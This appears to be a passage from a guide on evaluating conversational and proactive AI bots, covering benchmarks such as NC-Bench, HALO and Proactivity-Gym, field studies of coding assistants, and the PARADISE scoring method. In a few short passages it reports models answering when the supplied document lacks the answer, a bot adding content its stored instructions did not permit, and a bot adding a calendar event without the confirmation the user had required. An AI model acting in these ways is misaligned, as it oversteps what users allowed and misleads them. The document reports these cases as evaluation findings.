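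IBM's Natural Conversation Framework lists more than 120 such patterns. NC-Bench, released in January 2026, covers 14 of them. For each pattern, the researchers wrote at least 20 short conversations and removed the last reply, which the model being tested has to supply. An LLM judge then labels what the reply does, such as answering, repeating, paraphrasing or acknowledging, and fixed rules specify which labels pass.

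In one example, a user asks about an idea in Wittgenstein's philosophy, receives an explanation and says "Got it." A reply such as "Glad to help clarify!" passes, but a second explanation fails even if everything in it is true.

Seven models, all small or mid-sized, took the tests. They answered ordinary questions almost perfectly. Their weaknesses were mostly in saying too much:

| Situation | Passed | Most common failure |
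|---|---|---|
| The user asks the bot to repeat itself | 21.2% | Rephrasing (71% of failures) |
| The supplied document doesn't contain the answer | 47.1% | Answering anyway (100%) |
| The user signals that the exchange is over | 75.2% | Continuing to explain (81%) |
| The user withdraws a request | 83.6% | Continuing to answer (57%) |

Larger models did not consistently do better. Qwen-3B, one of the smallest, tied for first place on the basic tests with 91.1% and came last on the complex requests with 62.2%.

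The judge's labels seem fairly reliable. On 60 replies, it agreed with a human annotator on 78.3% of labels (κ = 0.75) and on 95% of pass or fail decisions (κ = 0.90). The first kappa is high for 78.3% agreement because chance agreement is less likely with several possible labels. But with only one annotator, we can't know whether a second person would have made the same choices.

Some of NC-Bench's rules may not matter to users. Repeating the same words makes sense when someone using a voice assistant didn't hear, but someone who types "What did you say?" can scroll up and may want a clearer version. The benchmark measures whether replies follow the patterns of human conversation, not whether users prefer them. Each test covers only one reply, so the benchmark can't detect a bot that gradually loses track over ten turns.

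### When smoothness misleads

A conversation can run smoothly because the bot has made something up. Every time a model failed NC-Bench's test with an unhelpful document, it answered when it should have admitted that it didn't have an answer. An annotator working through the six parts would find nothing to mark, because the reply was relevant and caused no repair. The user might also be content until they discovered the error.

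Some interruptions improve the result, such as when a bot asks a customer with two subscriptions which one to cancel. The annotator can judge whether a clarifying question was worthwhile by checking whether a different answer would have changed what the bot did next.

Even a real misunderstanding may do little harm. Komma and colleagues describe a user who asks for the score of the Giants game and hears about the New York football team. The user explains that they meant the San Francisco baseball team, and the assistant gives that team's latest result and the time of its next game. The researchers consider the whole conversation a good one, despite the failed first reply and the user's correction. The user got the right information after a few seconds' delay.

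Smoothness is most useful for comparing bots on the same tasks, with task success reported beside it. If two bots answer the same number of questions correctly, the one with fewer repairs and repeated questions is probably better. If the smoother bot answers fewer correctly, the evaluator should read its failed conversations before giving it credit for smoothness.

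## Measuring bots that start the conversation

A proactive bot often messages people who are busy with something else. Time, interaction counts, satisfaction, sentiment and smoothness remain useful, but several change meaning, and none directly measures how much an interruption disrupts the person.

### How each measure changes meaning

| Measure | Reactive bot | Proactive bot |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion time | High: slow replies, much checking or a hard task. Low: the bot helped, if the result is right | High: interruptions may have slowed the user's own work. Low: the bot removed work, or the user accepted suggestions without checking |
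| Interaction count | High: strong demand or many repairs. Low: quick answers, little demand or users giving up | High: the bot's settings make it send a lot. Low: the bot holds back, or misses moments when it could help |
| User satisfaction | High: users liked the help they asked for. Low: the help was poor or slow | High: the help was welcome, or annoyed users have switched the bot off. Low: the help was poor, badly timed or too frequent |
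| Sentiment | Negative: usually a bad reply or a frustrating task | Negative: possibly just a bad moment. Often missing, because many users don't reply |
| Conversational smoothness | High: few delays and repairs. Low: misunderstandings | High: possibly because nobody answered. Low: the bot misjudged what the user was doing |

With a reactive bot, the task to time is usually the one the user brought to it. A proactive bot can interrupt an unrelated task, so the evaluator has to time the user's main work, including the parts that don't involve the bot. A reminder may take four seconds to close but delay the user by a minute if they have to find their place again.

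Measuring user satisfaction requires at least two questions, one about the help and one about the interruption. A user may find a suggestion excellent but badly timed because it came during a phone call. Similarly, a user who replies "not now" is complaining about the timing.

The rules for marking smoothness also need to change. Annotators normally call a reply irrelevant if it doesn't address the user's latest message, but a bot that starts the exchange has no such message. They have to judge relevance against what the user was doing at the time, so the log must record that activity.

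### Turns, effort and silence

When a user starts a conversation with a bot, the number of user turns roughly measures the effort the user chose to spend. When the bot starts it, the main burden on the user is noticing the message, reading it and getting back to work, none of which the log records as a user turn. Someone who receives 20 unrequested messages in a day and answers two has the same number of user turns as someone who asked two questions, but has been interrupted far more often.

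Turn counts can also mislead in the other direction. If a bot offers to fix an error and the user types "yes", that word may replace a long request. It makes sense to count separately the exchanges that users start, the exchanges that the bot starts and users answer, and the bot messages that nobody answers. The daily schedule of the coaching bot PITCH shows why a combined total is not very informative.

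Unanswered messages are hard to interpret. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested Codellaborator, an experimental programming assistant that monitors activity in a code editor and offers help or changes the code without being asked. They logged 398 such interventions. Users engaged with 53.3% of them, dismissed or undid another 12.1%, and ignored or did not notice the remaining 34.7%.

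Those 138 interventions may have been useless, or the users may never have seen them. Some users may have planned to come back later. Others may have read the message, learned what they needed and carried on, which is what a good reminder achieves. Even an active refusal is ambiguous. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype test with seven developers, who often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved.

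Better logging can partly explain why users ignore a message. The software can record whether and for how long the message was visible on the screen, and whether the user did what it suggested in the following minutes. Asking a small random sample of users "Did you see this?" helps explain the remaining cases. Until the reason is known, an evaluator should report ignored messages as their own category, not as refusals or approval.

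### Measures for interventions

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | Unrequested messages and actions ÷ hours of active work | Counts useful and useless ones alike |
| Acceptance rate | Interventions that the user opens, applies or agrees to ÷ all interventions | Opening a suggestion doesn't mean that it helped |
| Dismissal rate | Interventions that the user closes or refuses ÷ all interventions | May reflect the moment more than the content |
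| Ignore rate | Interventions with no response within a set time ÷ all interventions | Includes messages nobody saw |
| Time to resume work | Time from the end of the intervention to the next action on the interrupted task | People also pause without being interrupted |
| False detection rate | Moments when the bot acted needlessly ÷ all moments that needed no action | Needs someone to label the moments |
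| Missed need rate | Moments when the bot did nothing although help was needed ÷ all moments that needed help | Needs labels for moments that left no trace in the log |

The acceptance, dismissal and ignore rates should add up to 100%, with every intervention in the denominator. Evaluators also need to define "accept" carefully. Kuo and colleagues counted opening a suggestion in the chat window as engagement, but the developer may still have rejected the suggestion after reading it.

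Evaluators need to compare the time people take to resume work after a bot's message with their usual pauses, because people also stop to think when no bot interrupts them. If developers take 25 seconds to start typing again after closing a message, but pause for 10 seconds at similar moments when no message appears, the interruption delayed them by about 15 seconds, in addition to the time they spent reading.

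In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of methods for building and testing such bots, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting false interventions per hour as well. Accuracy is a poor guide when so few moments call for action. The survey also describes a way to score timing. Each need gets a window in which help would be useful, and only interventions within it count as on time. Only one alert per need counts as a success, and repeats lower the score. A bot that mentions rain five times before the user leaves home gets credit for one reminder and loses points for the other four.

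### False detections and missed needs

The formulas for the last two measures in the table come from *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026), a test in which a bot reads a user's chat messages and keeps the user's timetable up to date. At each time step, new messages arrive and the bot can add, change or delete events, or leave the timetable unchanged.

false detection rate = Σ 1(P_t > 0 and G_t = 0) ÷ Σ 1(G_t = 0)

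missed need rate = Σ 1(P_t = 0 and G_t > 0) ÷ Σ 1(G_t > 0)

P_t is the number of changes the bot makes at step t, and G_t is the number the correct answer requires. 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so each sum counts time steps.

A bot that never acts has a false detection rate of 0% and a missed need rate of 100%, and a bot that always acts has the reverse. Real bots fall in between, and where they fall can depend heavily on their instructions. Li and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 with a prompt that encouraged it to be proactive and, separately, with one that made it first reason about whether a response was necessary. They also had people do the task.

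Suppose a bot checks for something to do 200 times in an eight-hour day, and ten of those checks call for action. The last three rows of the table apply the published rates to this hypothetical day.

| | Eager prompt | Deliberating prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detection rate | 96.9% | 26.5% | 0% |
| Missed need rate | 1.4% | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| Needs acted on, out of 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
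| Needless interventions | 184 | 50 | 0 |
| Needless interventions per hour | 23 | 6.3 | 0 |

The deliberating prompt misses 0.7 more needs a day and avoids 134 needless interventions. Few users would object to that trade unless the missed need was important, such as catching a flight. But about 50 of the bot's 59 interventions are still needless. The false detection rate is only 26.5% because it divides the needless interventions by the 190 moments that needed nothing, not by the number of interventions. Detectors of unsatisfactory conversations have the same problem when such conversations are rare.

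The two errors don't always trade off. Without either prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a false detection rate of 96.5% and a missed need rate of 21.9%, and the deliberating prompt lowered both. The errors trade off when an evaluator adjusts how readily a given bot acts, but a more capable bot can make fewer of both.

Neither rate measures whether the bot did the right thing once it acted. GPT-5.1 had the lowest false detection rate of the models, 24.0%, but it produced completely correct timetables in only 26.7% of cases, compared with 90.5% for people. The chats were synthetic, with the correct answers known in advance. For a bot in real use, somebody has to supply those answers. Evaluators can pick random moments from the day, including ones when the bot did nothing, and ask the user that evening whether help would have been welcome. Requests that users made soon after the bot stayed silent can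 also point to missed needs.

### The break-even acceptance rate

Suppose a proactive bot intervenes twelve times a day. Each intervention takes 1.5 minutes of the user's attention, including the time to get back to work. The user accepts three of the twelve, and each of those saves 6 minutes.

net time = accepted × minutes saved − all interventions × minutes of attention

3 × 6 − 12 × 1.5 = 18 − 18 = 0

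The bot saves nothing overall. Its acceptance rate is 3 ÷ 12 = 25%, which is the break-even rate for these figures:

break-even acceptance rate = minutes of attention per intervention ÷ minutes saved per accepted intervention = 1.5 ÷ 6 = 25%

If a better design cut the attention each suggestion takes to 30 seconds, an acceptance rate of 8.3% would be enough to break even. If instead accepted suggestions typically saved only 2 minutes, the bot would need 75%. On the invented day above, counting every needed intervention as accepted, the deliberating prompt would have an acceptance rate of about 15%, and the user would lose about 34 minutes. With the eager prompt, the user would lose nearly four hours.

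An average can hide kinds of intervention that are worth keeping. If all three accepted suggestions were among the six that appeared just after the user finished a task, removing the other six would raise the net gain from zero to 9 minutes a day.

A bot with a higher acceptance rate isn't always more useful. Suppose each successful intervention saves the user 6 minutes, and every intervention, successful or not, takes 1.5 minutes. A bot that intervenes twice and succeeds both times has a rate of 100% and saves 2 × 6 − 2 × 1.5 = 9 minutes. One that intervenes twelve times and succeeds six times has a rate of 50% and saves 6 × 6 − 12 × 1.5 = 18 minutes. Tang and colleagues add that a high acceptance rate can come from selecting easy users or from persuasive defaults.

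The calculation is only as good as the figure for minutes saved. A user who accepts a bug fix might have found the bug alone two minutes later. Tang and colleagues therefore define a bot's value by comparison with silence, or with an existing system:

net value = (outcome with the bot − outcome with silence) − weight × (costs with the bot − costs with silence)

The costs include the user's burden, lost privacy and risk, and the weight converts them into the units of the outcome. Nobody can observe the same moment both with and without the intervention, so the comparison needs randomisation. They suggest a micro-randomised trial, in which the software decides at random whether to intervene at each opportunity. The evaluator then compares what users got done in, say, the next half hour with and without an intervention. The average includes ignored messages, so they reduce the measured benefit.

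A trial that withholds the bot's messages at some moments is less suitable for measuring effects that build up slowly, because a user who has grown tired of the bot is still tired of it when a message is withheld. Giving some people the bot for a month and others a version that only replies would catch these effects, but it requires many more people.

### Speed and disruption in Codellaborator

Completion time and users' reports can lead to different conclusions about a bot. In the Codellaborator experiment, 18 computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, such as an event scheduler, with up to 30 minutes for each. Every student used three versions of the assistant, all running on GPT-4, in varying order. The reactive version responded only to requests. The plain proactive version also sent messages and edited code unasked. The visible proactive version did the same, but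 showed a moving cursor and a short note about what it was doing. It also let users attach separate chats to particular lines of code.

| Version | Feeling of disruption (1–7) | Awareness of what the assistant was doing (1–7) | Time to interpret each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 1.56 | 6.56 | 34.5 seconds |
| Plain proactive | 4.61 | 4.17 | 19.8 seconds |
| Visible proactive | 3.78 | 5.44 | 18.7 seconds |

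The students passed all the tests in 50 of the 54 attempts. Completion time averaged 16 minutes 46 seconds and did not differ significantly between versions, although an experiment with 18 people could easily miss a difference of a few minutes. Still, several students described the proactive versions as more efficient and complained that they had to keep prompting the reactive one. The logs show no significant difference in how long they spent expressing each request, so the effort they complained about may have been in deciding what to ask.

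Pu and colleagues treat the shorter interpretation times as a sign that timely, relevant help is easier to use. Another explanation is that the proactive messages were simpler, since many just acknowledged a finished block of code and asked whether the user needed anything else. The statistical test also overstates the certainty of the result because it treats 857 exchanges from only 18 people as independent.

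The ratings clearly show that the proactive versions were more disruptive than the reactive one. It is less clear whether the visible cursor helped, because the gap between 4.61 and 3.78 could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Some students liked seeing where the assistant was working, but others found the cursor distracting.

The records of individual interventions were more useful to a designer than the times or the ratings. Users engaged with about two thirds of the messages that appeared after they ran their program, but ignored around half of those that appeared when they completed a block of code. Offers during long pauses were unwelcome because people were often thinking. The assistant also treated some comments in the code as requests when they were notes that the students had written to themselves. There were 18 disruptions while students were writing planned code and only four during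 debugging, when they were often waiting for feedback.

### Test results and preferences in "Need Help?"

A proactive bot can improve people's work and still annoy them. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 65 students write code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The study used GPT-4o, now an old model, but its comparison of designs is still useful.

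The standard version waited for the user to pause and showed up to three suggestions, with at least 20 seconds between batches. The preview version could also show how a suggestion would change the user's code. The persistent version waited only 5 seconds and showed up to five suggestions.

| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed over ordinary chat | Users who preferred it to ordinary chat |
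|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| Preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three versions raised the number of tests passed, but the differences between them are too small to rank them, given standard errors of 5 to 6 points. About half as many people preferred the persistent version as the standard one, and some called it distracting and annoying. An evaluator who looked only at the tests could have released a bot that many users would switch off. The persistent version also lacked some of the standard version's guiding instructions, so its higher frequency may not fully explain why fewer people preferred it.

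Users of the persistent version opened more suggestions per task (9.5 versus 6.4) but copied fewer of them into their code (2.1 versus 3.1). These differences were not statistically significant, but the pattern is plausible. Counting only opened suggestions would have made the persistent version look more successful, even though it was less popular.

The experiment doesn't show that proactivity itself caused the gains, because the proactive assistant could also read the user's code, while the ordinary one saw only what the user typed or pasted into the chat. One participant called the ordinary assistant nearly useless because it had no context. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary assistant the same access to the code.

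In the log, participants used the suggestions' accept and delete buttons 75 times, 69 of them to accept. That would give an acceptance rate of 92%, which is misleading because it leaves out every suggestion that people copied, previewed or ignored without using either button. Chen and colleagues also point out that suggestions with a low acceptance rate can help indirectly, for example when users read one, notice a problem and solve it their own way.

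### Five days with professional developers

Kuo and colleagues tested their assistant, ProAIDE, with 15 professional developers doing their normal work over five days, whereas students in an experiment have one task and no other responsibilities. ProAIDE was part of Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, and suggested ways to improve code quality. It intervened 229 times, at three kinds of moments.

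Developers engaged with 52% of ProAIDE's 155 offers to review their code after a commit. ProAIDE also offered help when it classified a developer's request to the AI as ambiguous. Developers engaged with 46% of these 35 offers, dismissed 23% and ignored 31%. They responded worst to the 39 offers that came after they rejected an AI edit, engaging with 31% and dismissing 62%. One developer said these offers felt like advertising.

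Kuo and colleagues conclude that timing matters greatly, which fits the Codellaborator logs, where people also responded better at natural breaks. But the field study didn't assign the moments at random, and the offers themselves differed. Some were to review finished work, while others were to retry something the AI had just got wrong. To isolate the effect of timing, the evaluator would have to make the same offer at randomly chosen moments.

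Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret suggestions in chats that ProAIDE started and 101.4 seconds in chats they started themselves. Timing ended when they accepted or copied a suggestion, so the averages exclude suggestions they read and rejected. Developers may also have started chats themselves for their harder questions. The gap is evidence that proactive suggestions can be quick to use, but it doesn't measure time saved.

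The developers gave ProAIDE a System Usability Scale score of 72.8, slightly above average, and 66% thought it helped them finish tasks faster. Only 27% rated its chat suggestions reliable, so developers can evidently find a bot easy to use without trusting its advice.

Engagement stayed steady over the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8, so the later rates come from a smaller group whose users may have liked the feature more.

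### What the 2026 benchmarks score

Field studies are slow and involve few people, so developers can use benchmarks to compare models before running a field study. Three recent benchmarks differ in how they define good initiative and in who judges it.

| | HALO | *π-BENCH* | Proactivity-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test material | 400 scenarios from everyday life and work | 100 tasks for five simulated users | 10 scenarios of 7 to 10 simulated days |
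| What it scores | Whether an action, or doing nothing, was acceptable, and what was wrong with its timing or extent | Share of unstated needs met without the user supplying them, and share of the task completed | Quality of the work, use of time, and trust |
| Who judges | 20 human annotators | Rules and language models | Rules and language models, plus a separate study with 30 people |
| Best result | 72.9% acceptable | 67.0% for needs and 67.6% for completion, from different models | 65.1 out of 100 for work, 51.7% for use of time |

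Only *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's judgements to score the models. It collected 8,000 responses from ten models. Annotators saw the events and evidence available to the model, decided whether its response was acceptable, and labelled bad responses as premature or belated, and as insufficient or excessive.

Whether a bot stays within its permissions can matter as much as what it says. In one scenario, the stored instructions allowed the bot to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that and passed. Another added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator marked its message as excessive.

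Premature or excessive help accounted for 61.2% of the rejected responses, which agrees with the high false detection rates in the timetable test. HALO also gives credit for doing nothing when no help was needed. On the same 623 moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened far more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Compared with Flash, Pro gained 5.9 percentage points from additional acceptable interventions but lost 20.7 from moments when it should have left the user alone. A benchmark that scored only the interventions would have favoured Pro, even though it did worse overall.

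Pei and colleagues had only one annotator judge each response, so their data can't be used to measure how often two people would have agreed. The annotators also judged invented situations and didn't have to live with the interruptions themselves. The benchmark tests each moment separately, so it doesn't measure how annoyance builds up over repeated interruptions.

*π-BENCH* (2026) measures a different kind of initiative, because most of its conversations begin with a request from the user. The request leaves things out, such as a preferred file format that the user mentioned in a previous session. The score is

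proactivity = (needs the bot met unprompted + needs it asked about) ÷ all unstated needs

Proactivity is the share of a task's unstated needs that the bot meets or asks about before the user raises them. If a task has five such needs and the bot meets two, asks about one and waits for the user to supply the other two, it scores 60%. Completeness is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfies. A passive bot can do well on completeness because the simulated user eventually tells it everything. GPT-5.4 completed about 66% of the checklist for a researcher and 67% for a marketer, but its proactivity score was 46% for the researcher and 78% for the marketer.

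Human experts designed and reviewed the tasks, but they don't judge the results. The proactivity score works much like one minus the missed need rate, and it doesn't penalize false detections. A bot that asks ten needless questions along with the right one scores as well as a bot that asks only the right one, even though the user has ten more questions to answer. Evaluators could fix this by also reporting the number of questions asked.

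Proactivity-Gym, which Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) describe in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, goes furthest in following consequences over time. What the bot does on Monday can change what happens on Wednesday, and simulated users react to its actions. Part of the trust score is how often the bot takes the level of initiative the user prefers, which may be preparing something quietly, suggesting it or carrying it out. Claude Opus 5 did the best work overall but matched users' preferred level only 52.4% of the time.

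LLM judges also rated trust from the interaction history, but they seemed to miss this problem. Their ratings followed the quality of the work fairly closely (r = 0.70), and they gave Claude Opus 5 scores of 4.60 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.72 for understandability.

People reacted much more strongly than the LLM judges. Oh and colleagues showed 30 students and professionals logs from a simulated week. In one, a user asks the bot always to get confirmation before adding study sessions to the calendar. The bot complies, then later adds a session without asking, though the session is correct and conflicts with nothing. Across such logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the bot's behaviour went from matching the user's wishes to violating them, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to matching them. The LLM judges and the people rated different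 logs, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it is a good reason not to rely on an LLM judge to measure trust.

Only 26.7% of the same participants accepted correct help that competed with what they were doing, while 97.8% accepted help that was prepared overnight but needed correcting in the morning. These answers suggest that an acceptance rate can depend more on when the bot does the work than on how well it does it. But the participants were responding to written scenarios, and people may be less patient with a real draft full of mistakes.

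Tang and colleagues examined 13 other datasets and studies of proactive bots. Eleven measured no outcomes for people, and two measured them only over short sessions. None followed the same individuals over a longer period, which is needed to learn whether users still want a bot's interventions after several months.

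## Combining the measures into one model

When an evaluator compares two bots on all these measures, each will often win on some of them. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) describes a comparison of two train-timetable systems in which one succeeded more often but had conversations about twice as long. The researchers could not tell which difference mattered more. PARADISE estimates how strongly each measure is related to users' satisfaction ratings, then uses those estimates to combine the measures into a single score.

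### The formula

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) is task success, and each cᵢ is a dialogue cost, meaning a quantity that should be kept low, such as turns, time or repairs. The weights α and wᵢ set how much each one counts. N converts every quantity to a standard score so that different units, such as seconds and repairs, can be added.

To measure task success, the evaluator gives users tasks with known answers and lists the items that the user and the bot must exchange. For a train enquiry, these might be the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. Kappa then measures how closely the results of the conversations match the answer key, correcting for chance as it does with two annotators.

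Walker and colleagues square each possible value's share of the answer key and add up the squares to estimate the share of items that would be right by chance. In their invented test of 100 conversations with each of two bots, agent A got 79.5% of the items right and agent B 59%. The chance share is 7.9%, so kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) ÷ (1 − 0.079) = 0.78 for A and, by the same calculation, 0.56 for B.

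That chance share is low because it pools all four items, which counts mistaking a city for a time of day as a possible error. The chance share for the departure city alone is 26.5%. Agent A got 78% of departure cities right, which gives a kappa of 0.70. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can inflate kappa and suggest averaging the kappas of the separate items.

A misunderstanding that the user and the bot clear up before the end does not lower kappa, but the repairs count as a cost. Walker, Litman and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* that kappa gives a bot the same credit for finding a slow train as for finding an express, and doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. For tasks that don't break down into a list of items, such as writing code, the evaluator can replace kappa with another measure of success.

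The standard score is the distance from the average, in standard deviations:

N(x) = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Users also rate their satisfaction, and multiple linear regression finds the weights that bring the predicted ratings closest to the actual ones. Since every predictor is measured in standard deviations, a weight of 0.8 means a relationship twice as strong as a weight of 0.4.

### Sixteen users and two train-timetable agents

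Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with a smaller invented data set, in which eight users talk to each agent. Agent A asks users to confirm what it heard by answering yes or no. Agent B builds the confirmation into its next question, for example by asking what time the user wants to leave Turin.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction (ratings ran from 1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
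| Mean kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Users with every item right | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Mean number of utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Mean number of repairs | 27 | 10.1 |

An utterance is roughly a sentence, so one turn can contain several. Agent A is more successful but needs far more repairs. The regression gives this equation:

performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

Across all 16 users, mean kappa is 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the mean number of repairs is 18.5 with a standard deviation of 12.3. Agent A is therefore 0.24 standard deviations above average on success and 0.69 above average on repairs:

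0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44

Agent B scores 0.44. The two agents' scores are equal and opposite because standard scores average zero over the whole sample and the two groups are the same size. The scores only show how the agents compare with each other, so 0.44 doesn't mean that B is good.

The difference is only a trend (p < 0.07). The four B users who got every item right needed at most three repairs and gave ratings of 5 or 6, while the other four needed 18 to 22 repairs and gave ratings of 1 or 2. With so much variation, eight users per agent are too few to establish a difference. The test also treats the weights as known, although they were estimated from the same 16 people, so the true uncertainty is larger.

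An evaluator who has these users' ratings can already see that they preferred B. The equation is more useful for suggesting why, and for estimating satisfaction later without another survey. It can also score part of a conversation. In the invented data, A's method of correcting a misheard departure city scores −0.28 and B's scores 0.45, which would be a reason to use B's. This assumes that the weights for whole conversations also hold for parts of them, which Walker and colleagues say researchers should test.

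### Why the number of utterances drops out

The first regression also included the number of utterances, but this was not a significant predictor. The equation without it explains 92% of the variance. Conversations with many repairs are long, and the two counts correlate at 0.91, so adding the utterance count to an equation that already includes repairs raises that figure by less than one percentage point.

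Users may still mind long conversations. In the same 16 rows, satisfaction correlates at −0.91 with utterances and at −0.88 with repairs, so length alone predicts satisfaction slightly better than repairs alone. With utterances in place of repairs, the equation still explains 87% of the variance, but the weight on task success falls from 0.40 to 0.23 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. A designer using the first equation would work on misunderstandings, while one using the second might just shorten the conversations. Because repairs and length rise together, these data can't show which designer is right, but an experiment that changes one without the other could.

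Hajdinjak and Mihelič explain that when two predictors are highly correlated, small errors in the data can change the weights a great deal. They advise removing one predictor from any pair whose correlation is above 0.7 or below −0.7, and keeping the one more significantly related to satisfaction. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, followed this rule for a coding assistant and dropped the number of turns, which correlated at 0.98 with another predictor.

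The rule is sensible, but in the train example it would probably keep utterances and drop repairs, the opposite of what Walker and colleagues did. Listing the removed predictors and what they correlated with therefore helps prevent readers from taking a predictor's absence as proof that it doesn't matter.

After this step, Hajdinjak and Mihelič recommend backward elimination. The evaluator starts with all the remaining predictors and repeatedly removes the one whose removal increases the prediction error least. The evaluator stops when the next removal would increase the error by more than a preset amount. Hajdinjak and Mihelič also advise converting predictions back to the original rating scale, where the relative errors are usually smaller.

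### Two experiments, two different equations

The invented data fit the equation unusually well. Hajdinjak and Mihelič applied PARADISE to real conversations with a spoken weather service under development. Users had to find a particular forecast and then ask questions about a described situation. In both experiments a hidden person interpreted the users' speech. That person also decided what the system should do next in the first experiment, while software did so in the second.

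| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 76 | 68 |
| Predictors of overall satisfaction, with weights | Replies that the information was unavailable (−0.69), replies directing the user to available information (−0.16) | Share of the system's moves that checked earlier details (−0.30), time per task (−0.23), kappa (0.18) |
| Variance explained | 58% | 26% |
| Variance explained before removing outliers | 44% | 18% |

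The two equations have no predictor in common, possibly because the systems were different. Users of the first were unhappy when it had no forecast to offer, whereas the second fairly consistently steered people towards forecasts that existed. Kappa was also a weak predictor, partly because a person was interpreting the speech. It averaged 0.94 and 0.98, and varied too little to explain much.

The 58% and 26% are optimistic because Hajdinjak and Mihelič first removed about 10% of the data as outliers. This is common practice in regression, but unusual conversations may be what an evaluator most needs to understand. The lower figures better show how well the equation describes everyone who used the service.

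They also tried predicting the sum of only the four survey answers that they thought reflected how the system managed the conversation: whether it understood the user, how easy the task was, how quickly it replied and whether it behaved as expected. This explained 59% of the variance in the first experiment and 46% in the second. The increase from 26% to 46% is less impressive than it looks because one reason they chose these four answers was that the equations could predict them well. An evaluator should choose which answers to add up before fitting the equations.

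### Whether the weights carry over to other bots

In 1997, Walker and colleagues advised caution in applying one bot's weights to other bots or tasks. They recommended repeating the analysis on many systems to find out which predictors generalize.

In *Evaluating Response Strategies in a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue Agent*, Litman, Pan and Walker asked 12 researchers to do four tasks each with TOOT, a telephone service for train times. Their equation for predicting user satisfaction explained 47% of the variance. Its predictors were whether users thought they had succeeded, how well the system recognised their speech, and how often they interrupted it. In a similar study of ELVIS, a service for reading email by phone, the time taken replaced interruptions as a predictor.

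Actual task success was not a significant predictor in either equation. TOOT's users thought they had succeeded in 39 of 48 conversations, but they had in only 27. An equation fitted to their ratings therefore gives a bot a higher score when users think they have succeeded, even if they haven't. Time taken was not significant for TOOT either, but it became significant when Litman and colleagues analysed only the 39 conversations in which users thought they had succeeded. Perhaps people start to care about speed once they believe they have the right answer.

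Later research is divided on whether one model can work across different systems and users. Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000), in *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, tested their equations on conversations not used to fit them and concluded that they generalise well across three systems. But Möller (2005), in *Towards generic quality prediction models for spoken dialogue systems*, found that changing either the users or the system's configuration significantly affected the predictions. Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems*, wrote that nobody had yet found a common model for different systems and users. The three systems in the 2000 study came from one research programme, which may be why the equations generalised.

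Predictions can be poor even for new users of the same bot. *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments* (Engelbrecht and Möller, 2007) compares how well equations predicted the judgments of people whose data they were fitted to with how well they predicted those of people left out of the fit.

| | Variance explained, users in the fit | Variance explained, users left out |
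|---|---|---|
| Home-control system, 28 users | 58% | 20% |
| Restaurant guide, 40 users | 47% | 24% |

Group averages were much easier to predict than individual ratings, which include a lot of personal variation that averages out. For the home-control system, both predicted and real satisfaction fell quickly once the system recognised fewer than 73% of words. For the restaurant guide, the equation predicted a large drop in ratings when a synthetic voice replaced a recorded human one, but it missed the difference between two human voices.

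This makes the method more useful than the 20% suggests, since evaluators usually compare versions of a bot, not individual users. However, the people left out of the fit had used the same versions as the people in it, so the experiment doesn't show that the equation would predict the average rating of a version nobody has tried, which is what a developer would most want to know.

A larger sample does not solve the problem either. Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, used about 32,000 conversations with Athena, a casual chat bot that competed in Amazon's Alexa Prize. Their best model of ratings explained only 13.6% of the variance, while a model of conversation length explained about 86%. They suggest that length may be the more reliable target for training such bots automatically, but being easy to predict doesn't make length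 a good sign of quality, and it correlated with the ratings at only 0.134.

Evaluators using PARADISE should therefore fit the weights to the bot's own users, test them on people left out of the fit, and refit them after any major change. A proactive bot needs a separate equation, since none of these includes the burden of an unrequested message.

### Reporting the measures side by side

Evaluators can also leave the measures separate. A table of task success, time, repairs and satisfaction shows what each bot is good at without needing weights, but someone still has to choose between the bots. *A method to standardize usability metrics into a single score* argues that business leaders find several usability figures at once hard to digest, and that an analyst can accidentally promote one figure over the others.

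A single score is easier to use but lets strength on one measure make up for weakness on another. Given the weights and standard deviations in the train example, avoiding one repair makes up for a loss of about 0.055 in kappa. An agent that avoids ten repairs per conversation could lose 0.55 in kappa, more than half the distance between perfect results and random ones, and keep the same score. Few companies would accept that loss in an agent that handles refunds or medical appointments.

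### Minimum levels

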